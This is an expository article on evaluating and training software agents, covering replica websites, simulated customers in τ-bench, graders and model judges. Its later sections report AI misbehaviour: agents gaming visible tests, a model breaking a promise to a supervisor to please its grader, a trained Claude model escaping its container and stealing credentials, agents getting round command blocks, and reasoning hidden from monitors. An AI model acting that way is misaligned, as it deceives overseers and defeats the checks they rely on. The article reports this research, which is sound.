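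The method of judging could also contribute to the gap between live sites and replicas. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) judged the same recorded runs in two ways. Requiring recorded evidence of success, instead of predicting whether the agent had probably succeeded, could remove most of one agent's lead over another. On *WebHarbor*'s replicas, GPT-6 Astra, working through the browser, passed 86.7% of the 306 test tasks when judged by scripts that check the outcome, and 95.4% when judged by an agent. That 8.7-point difference is about as large as some of the differences between live sites and replicas. With scores this high, the replicas can no longer separate the strongest models well.

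Training on replicas of websites carries over to live sites. The team trained a small agent in the replicas and compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which started from the same model but trained on live websites. The replica-trained agent scored 81.2% on WebVoyager, compared with 74.1% for OpenWebRL-4B, and 70.4% compared with 67.0% on a second live benchmark. None of the training replicas were of WebVoyager's sites. The scores exclude runs invalidated by bot checks or similar obstacles, so they show that the agent can use live pages once it reaches them.

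Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, argue that the sim-to-real gap is much smaller on the web than in robotics, provided the copy faithfully reproduces a site's functions and state changes. Their agents performed better on the original sites after training only on clones. But the originals were WebArena's self-hosted sites, which have no bot checks, other shoppers or weekly redesigns. The experiment therefore supports the claim about copied functions but provides little evidence about the other ways live sites differ from clones.

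*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 purchases, bookings, applications and similar tasks on 144 live sites. The agent uses the real site, but a program captures and blocks the final request that would complete the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, far below its results on established benchmarks in controlled environments. Those benchmarks use different tasks, so the drop does not measure the gap between copies of sites and live ones. The models tested also predate GPT-6 Astra.

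The recordings are more useful for understanding why agents failed. Some agents kept retrying pages designed to keep bots out. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but did not press the button. Because the test blocks the purchase request before it reaches the shop, it cannot show what an agent would do if the shop declined the card or charged it twice.

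## Simulated users

A container can hold an exact copy of a shop's software but not the shop's customers. Most tests of customer-service agents therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer and replies to the agent's messages. It corresponds to a sim agent in a traffic simulation.

### How a language model plays the customer

In τ-bench, the model that plays the customer starts with written instructions that the agent never sees. For the return of the water bottle, they give the customer's name and postcode along with her request. They also set her mood: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The test then runs as follows:

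1. The simulated customer opens with a request.
2. The agent looks up records, changes the database or writes to her. She sees its messages but not its tool calls.
3. The language model reads its instructions and the whole conversation so far, then writes her next message.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until she sends a stop marker.
5. A program checks the final database and the agent's messages.

The last step works only if the instructions allow a single correct outcome. If they didn't specify how she wants the refund paid, she might choose a different method in each run. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each set of instructions with an agent, read the conversation, and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities.

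The customer's wording and the agent's choices still vary between runs, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row averaged about 25%. A later version, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools, as when a support agent and a customer solve a problem together (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

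### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults online to replace the simulated customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, each set in a shop or an airline. Three people did each task and then answered a survey about the agent. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

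The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

To measure how closely each model resembled the human customers, the researchers defined the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six components scored out of 100. Four of them compare behaviour. For each behaviour, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase, let *M* be the simulator's figure and *H* the people's. The score is

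100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each component averages several such scores.

The fifth component compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured how far the two rates differed at each level, and subtracted the weighted average difference from 100. The sixth component is calculated similarly, from the differences between a person's survey answers about a conversation and the model's answers about it.

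| Component | What it compares | People with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | How much customers reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and objections | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
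| Success | The agent's success rate by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

About two-thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style and ratings, which may matter little to a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just 60.3 overall but matched the human figure of 91.9 for success, so it might be the better simulator for that developer.

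### Why simulated customers are easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues say the simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

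Simulated customers also rarely push back. When the agent pulled up the wrong airline booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to a different one. But the evidence on reactions to errors is rough, because the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all of a customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found a similar lack of friction when it compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations from 16 kinds of chatbot application.

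It is less clear which of these traits raises the success rate. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user, which moved the average score by 15.2 points. The simulated users most often broke their instructions by revealing information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the score, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs. Early disclosure therefore does not necessarily explain why the agent succeeds more often.

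Part of the difference may come from mistakes by the people playing customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed τ-bench conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real customers also forget things and misunderstand, but they are less likely to forget what they came for than someone who has just read it on a task sheet. The 14-point gap between 63.6% and 77.8% may therefore overstate how much harder real customers would be than simulated ones.

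Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the simulator by changing its prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some traits became more human. The share of polite messages, for example, fell from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. The average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 points. This test of one prompt on one model shows that correcting one trait can disturb others, but it does not show that prompting cannot work.

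### When the customer and the database disagree

The people in the study often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. In 33% of those it marked as successes, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded.

These figures do not show which side was right. A customer sees only the conversation, so she may be satisfied with an agent that promised the correct refund but entered the wrong one. The check is also imperfect, since other researchers have found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. It also gives the same pass to an agent that completes a request and an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden one.

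Simulated customers' ratings of the agent could not replace people's. As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the width of the scale, and its overall score was too high by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Differences between groups of customers

A simulator could match customers on average and still be wrong about many of them. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks on which GPT-4o, acting as the agent, had an average success rate of 50% with a simulated customer. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through the same tasks with GPT-4o.

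The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who mainly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore about right for the first group and more than ten points too high for the second.

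The two groups wrote messages of about the same length and politeness, so comparing those traits would not have revealed the problem. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of the second group's conversations, compared with 25.2% of the first group's. Because the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot isolate the effect of dialect. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

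Runs with simulated customers also predicted poorly which tasks would be hard with real people. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed in three of five. The first result is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks, since the agent had failed some of them five times by bad luck and would have done better in any repeat.

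Changing the prompt again reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. Making the simulator less polite lowered the average error across difficulty levels by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using a Kenyan name and city raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

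### Building better simulated users

A simulated user can work better when its prompt describes a particular person than when it gives general advice on sounding human. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine chat models for maths tutoring or for writing documents. GPT-4o played each person, with or without a profile drawn from that person's conversation, and rated the chat models. For tutoring, the profile covered habits such as message length and how the person asked for clarification. With profiles, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. Testing this way cost less than 3% as much as testing with people. But the profiles came from the same conversations as the human ratings, so the match might be weaker for new users. The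 chat models also had no tools to call.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this simulator and five others on agents that build things such as web apps and games. They replayed 351 real sessions with nine agents and compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with one based on real users' reactions. The *SimulatorArena* method came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users but ordered only 26 pairs correctly. With nine agents, a difference of four pairs could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a simulator's rankings directly instead of relying on its realism.

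The same study tested measures of realism by deliberately spoiling a simulator. When the researchers told it to favour one agent, normal batches of conversations scored higher than spoiled ones on the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they told it to approve broken work, the figure was 55%. Even without such instructions, a simulated user called both agents' work "perfect" although one had delivered a logo and banner and the other had only written prompts for making them. Even if its messages are natural, a simulator that approves everything cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones.

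Developers can also train the simulator on real users' messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) judges simulators by the quality of the assistants trained with them. The researchers trained copies of a small chat assistant against different simulators, then asked 283 people to compare the results on writing tasks. The assistant won 51% of comparisons with its original version after training against a role-playing model, which is no better than chance, and 58% after training against a simulator trained on real messages. On a benchmark of real requests, a larger simulator brought a significant gain only if it had been trained on real messages.

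This success has not yet carried over to tool-using agents. The four specialised simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the User-Sim Index, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. The researchers blame the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. This difficulty matters less in open-ended chat than when a simulated customer must remember which items to return. Newer training methods reward a simulator when a judge cannot tell its reply from the real user's. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), human judges also found the resulting messages more lifelike. However, a simulator's ranking can still depend on the test. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its trained simulator narrowly beat Claude Opus 5 on a broad index of simulation ability, but the same simulator came last of the six in the study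 by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues.

### Combining simulation with a smaller human check

Zhou, Sun and colleagues' human baseline has limits. The participants were crowd workers in the United States, mostly native English speakers, who acted out someone else's request and spoke to only one agent. When the researchers tried five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking stayed largely the same, but they had no human conversations with that agent for comparison. Findings from customer service for a shop and an airline also may not apply well to coding or medical conversations.

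They advise comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same with human users. Agreement between several simulators makes a result less likely to depend on the behavior of one model, but the simulators may all be too cooperative in the same way.

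The number of conversations with real users needed to check a simulated result depends on the size of the difference to be detected. With 100 independent conversations, a success rate of 64% has a standard error of about five points. That is probably enough to detect an inflation of 14 points, but not to tell which of two agents is better if their success rates differ by three points.

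## Deciding whether a software agent succeeded

To count how many of 100 customers an agent served correctly, a developer needs a way to tell success from failure. A driving simulator provides much of this automatically, because it tracks every vehicle's exact position and can report collisions, lane departures and progress at every time step. These measures miss some bad driving, such as a car forcing its way into a queue, and can even reward it, as with the policy that used the oncoming lane to avoid a penalised stop line. But the simulator detects a collision whatever caused it, so nobody has to foresee the mistake that led to it.

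Software mistakes have no common sign. A refund to the wrong customer is just as valid a database entry as a refund to the right one, so someone has to write a test to catch the error. That test often runs only once, after the agent has taken hundreds of actions. But it can be exact, for example by checking whether the order shows a refund of $54.04.

### Unit tests and database comparisons

A *unit test* runs part of a program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source projects, an agent edits a project's code and succeeds if the edited code passes the tests. Unit tests are repeatable and take few resources to run, and they catch code that crashes or computes a wrong answer for a tested input.

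Tests miss errors on inputs they don't cover, and they can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

An agent that can see the tests can also write code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for this in 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The agent could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database program, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The written specification required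 these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers measured

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the coding agent Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under each of three search procedures. The largest gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. It reached 100 points above 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

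One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Other failures were subtler, such as features that worked separately but did not share data. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tried and failed to make the parts work together would produce the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which could reflect either greater skill or less cheating. Hidden tests also work only while they play no part in training, because an agent rewarded for passing them can learn to game them too.

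A database comparison, as in τ-bench, detects a wrong refund however the agent arrived at it, and accepts any series of actions that leads to the right result. It misses anything that doesn't change the database, such as a false promise to the customer. An agent can also pass without doing anything useful. If the shop's rules forbid a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that crashes at the first message passes. An agent with direct access to the database could add the expected entry without calling the refund function, and it would pass even though the customer never received her money.

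### Checklists and model judges

Much of good service leaves nothing in a database, so developers also have language models score an agent's work. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, break each turn of a conversation into yes-or-no questions for a judge model. In one example, a van costs more than the user's $500 target, and an item on the checklist asks whether the agent suggests something cheaper instead of going on to write a caption. Each item states what counts as a pass, which other items the agent must satisfy first, and how much the item weighs. The weights in a turn add up to 1, and the reward for a conversation of *L* turns is

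R = (1/L) Σₜ Σ_c w_tc · s_tc

Here *w_tc* is the weight of item *c* in turn *t*, and *s_tc* is 1 if the agent satisfied that item after its prerequisites, and 0 otherwise. A turn in a refund conversation might assign weights of 0.3 to finding the right order, 0.5 to registering the right return and 0.2 to telling the customer the amount. An agent that does everything except tell the customer the amount scores 0.8, whereas it would score 0 on a single pass-or-fail check.

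Yes-or-no questions make the judge's decisions less random than an open-ended score. But Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding individual steps could amplify errors by the judge and the language model that simulated the tools, so they used detailed questions but assigned rewards to longer stretches of the conversation.

An eight-billion-parameter agent trained with these rewards scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench, 10 points higher on BFCL-V4 and 12 points higher on ToolSandbox than the same agent trained only on examples. Those benchmarks have their own scoring, so the agent had learned more than how to satisfy the training judge.

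A checklist still covers only what its author thought of. In CM2, a language model writes the checklist from a recorded conversation, so the checklist may penalise a good solution that the recording did not contain. An agent could also pass by mentioning a cheaper van that does not exist, if the judge does not compare the offer with the tool results.

A developer can also ask a judge model for one overall score. The judge may then catch problems that nobody listed, but it may also reward qualities that nobody intended it to reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case at OpenAI. A reward model the company built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on its scores mentioned them more often, OpenAI used their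 answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT persistently mentioned goblins. A judge's slight preference for confident reports of success would be harder to notice than the goblins were.

### What human reviewers accept

People can notice faults that no test or checklist covers, but they are slow and disagree with one another. They also judge only what they can see, as did the people who disputed τ-bench's automatic check. Agents can learn to win human approval without doing the task well. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that learned to hover in front of a ball so that the person watching thought it had grabbed the ball. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* explains how training chatbots on users' approval can teach them to flatter.

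For code, a natural standard is whether a project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, would merge a change into the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared this standard with the automatic tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 reported problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Five models wrote the changes, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

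The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their automatic test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

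Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the change broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The gap was about as large when METR counted changes as successful if maintainers judged them at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to final details do not explain it. For 27 problems, maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

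The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may also do better. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

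### How often agents cheat

Maintainers may reject an agent's code even when the agent didn't cheat, so measuring reward hacking requires examining how the agent passed the tests. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. According to Rogero, the auditor flagged 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Scores on such a benchmark partly measure how well an agent can search for published fixes, which don't exist for a company's own unsolved bugs.

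Other measurements vary widely with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode. The newest results are much lower. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 such opportunities.

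Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor and another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, both found that they generally do, though GPT models were the exception for Cursor and Claude models were the exception for ImpossibleBench. *SpecBench* found the opposite, perhaps because the gap it measures also includes honest failures, which are more common in weaker models.

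### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking is a behaviour that can come from a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests. *Reward-seeking* is a broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and act on that. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one programming style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If *f* is one of the styles, the measure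 is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the users prefer it

A model scores above zero if it follows the grader's preferences, below zero if it follows users' preferences, and zero if it ignores both. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a model might recognise the prompt as a test.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or the company's leadership, but choices between parties other than the grader changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

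| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who ran only that test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the late version would behave under a different grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. An open model that had learned to reward hack had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But the main result comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning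 doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, and it is not yet clear which features of o3's training had that effect.

### What more environments would teach

Developers can now generate thousands of software environments. Greater variety should stop an agent from relying on the quirks of a few environments, but it could also favour reward-seeking.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to track how a trait can spread even though the reward does not mention it. In the simplest case, training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, and the share of attempts with the trait changes by

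Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where the trait is 1 for attempts that have it and 0 for the rest. Suppose that in 20% of attempts the agent first works out what the check examines. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.56 and the covariance is 0.048, so one round of training raises the trait's share from 20% to about 29%.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) reports that experiments with several training pipelines and models supported the framework.

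*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the strategy of finding out what the check rewards, more likely to emerge. If 10,000 practice runs are spread over ten environments, an agent gets 1,000 chances to learn the habits that suit each one. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, it gets only ten chances in each, but reward-seeking still gets practice in all 10,000 runs. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

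Doing what the user wants also works across environments, as long as the checks are sound. An agent that does this and one that seeks reward earn different rewards only where a check departs from what its designer intended. If 50 of 1,000 environments have a check that an agent can pass without doing the task, a reward-seeking agent can earn more in those 50 and just as much in the other 950. Adding sound environments makes the faulty ones a smaller share of training but never penalises reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument for why broader training may fail to remove it. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from auditing existing checks than from generating new environments.

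Training with faulty checks has done more damage in some experiments than in others. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments known to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its container, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to obtain an answer key. It never carried out such attacks before this training. The trained model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two open models that learned to hack coding environments without developing comparably severe behaviour.

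### Defences against reward hacking

The most direct defence is to make cheating impossible, but agents often look for other ways to cheat. When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked some of the commands that agents used to fetch solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get round the block. Asking agents not to cheat has not been reliable either. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero cites, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged, and the rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

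*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so that when it hacks, it is following instructions rather than learning to defy them. The technique doesn't stop the hacking, but it can limit what else the model learns from it. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the technique almost eliminated blatant misbehaviour in an Anthropic experiment, and that Anthropic uses it to train Claude. Rogero notes that it has known gaps and that researchers do not fully understand why it works.

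Developers can also have another model read the agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This helps them find faulty environments, but basing part of the reward on what that model finds can teach the agent to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. The company Goodfire instead bases part of the reward on signals inside the network. In one experiment, models received maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Booth reports that Goodfire's method sharply reduced cheating, though so far only in models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

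Another approach adds training that rewards good conduct directly. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. They wanted to know whether this conduct would carry over to situations unlike those in training. Benchmarks alone can't show this, because a reward-seeking model could also score well by satisfying the benchmarks' graders.

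## Training software agents in simulated environments

The check that decides whether an agent passed a test can also supply the reward for training it. To train an agent to handle refunds this way, a developer needs thousands of practice tasks and cannot let a half-trained agent handle real customers' money, so most of the practice happens in simulated environments.

### The training loop

One round of training works as follows:

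1. A language model invents a user's goal, a set of tools and the correct answer. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the user asks whether to take an umbrella to Leiden at the weekend, and the tool returns a weather forecast.
2. The agent attempts the task, usually several times. The environment answers each tool call, and the agent uses the reply to choose its next action.
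3. A program or a judge model scores each attempt.
4. Training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely, and the next round starts with the updated policy.

Most of the projects described below carry out the last step with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. PPO, the algorithm behind Gigaflow, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task with one another. The advantage of an attempt with reward *r* is

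A = (r − m) / s

where *m* is the average reward of the group and *s* is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts register the right refund, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so the two successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the six failures have one of about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

### Copying simulated runs or acting in the simulator

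A developer can also train an agent by imitation, using a simulator to produce complete example runs in advance and teaching the agent to predict the actions in them. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the simulator doesn't have to respond to the agent during training. But it has the same weakness as copying human drivers, since the agent never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

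*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods with Simia, which uses a language model in place of the tools. For imitation, GPT-5 or o4-mini received a list of tools, the rules and one example run, then wrote a whole new run in a single response, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tools' replies. A program repaired badly formatted calls and discarded runs that used unlisted tools. This process expanded about 5,000 example runs, set in an airline and a shop, to 90,000.

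For reinforcement learning, the agent made its own calls, and o4-mini wrote each reply and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. An error in the simulated replies can therefore carry over into the reward. For example, o4-mini might write a reply that shows a cancelled order as still active, then judge the outcome by that reply. The *EnvSimBench* paper, which checked simulated replies against real code, warns that agents trained on false replies learn from corrupted rewards.

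Imitation produced most of the improvement. The table gives average scores on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-Bench.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Imitating the example runs | 35.7 | 30.4 |
| Imitating the simulated runs | 49.3 | 40.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 42.8 |

Reinforcement learning lasted only 64 steps, so a longer run might have added more. The gain was larger on OfficeBench, which has tasks involving several office programs, and where the smaller model's score rose from 42.6 to 49.6. Another developer also did well with imitation alone. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 60 on τ²-Bench after training solely on simulated data, without dedicated reinforcement learning.

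Simia needed no access to the test environment, but its example runs closely matched τ²-Bench's airline and shop tasks. Its advantage was smaller on three other tests, which covered operating-system commands, online shopping and web browsing. Qwen3-8B averaged 40.6 on them after imitating the example runs and 42.6 after imitating the simulated ones. Some of the improvement on τ²-Bench may also have come from copying the decisions of GPT-5 and o4-mini, which both score higher on it than the models being trained.

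### What carried over to other tests

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to cover far more kinds of work. They had a language model divide 100 fields into narrower tasks and invent tools for each, which produced 73,883 usable tools. Another model simulated the tools' replies, and a 120-billion-parameter agent worked through the tasks. They then trained smaller models to predict the text of the agent's runs, without reinforcement learning.

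In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had agents find documentation of real tools online and use it to write and test 85 environments as working code. To generate a task, a program picks a chain of tools in which every required input comes either from the user or from an earlier tool. For instance, a user would not know a hotel's internal identifier, so a search for hotels has to come before the booking. A language model turns the chain into a request and then makes it vaguer, because people's requests tend to be vague.

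Xu and colleagues trained their models by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = a·R_calls + (1 − a)·R_data − c·L

R_calls measures how closely the agent's calls match a reference solution, R_data compares the final databases, and *L* penalises unnecessarily long runs. An agent that looks up an order twice before issuing the right refund would get full marks for the database but might lose some for its calls. In the researchers' tests, giving the calls and the database equal weight worked better than using either alone.

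Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, concentrated on difficulty. Their simulator is a language model that writes new tasks with reference answers, and it learns alongside the agent. If the agent solves a share *p* of a batch of tasks, the simulator's reward is

exp(−b·(p − 0.5)²)

which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The constant *b* sets how quickly the reward falls on either side. Guo and colleagues show for a simplified version of the problem that the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which also peaks at one half. GRPO shows why easy tasks are wasteful. With eight attempts at a task that the agent solves 95% of the time, all eight succeed in about two-thirds of groups, and those groups provide no signal.

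The table compares each model before and after training, and shows what kind of environment the test used.

| Training | Test | Kind of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simia, 8B | τ²-Bench, airline and shop | Executable replica, simulated customer | 23.8 | 51.0 |
| Simia, 7B | OfficeBench | Executable replica | 19.2 | 49.6 |
| SynthTools, 4B | API-Bank | Executable replica | 76.1 | 81.3 |
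| SynthTools, 4B | BFCL Live | Checks the written call | 43.2 | 53.8 |
| EnvFactory, 8B | BFCL, several turns | Executable replica | 41.3 | 49.0 |
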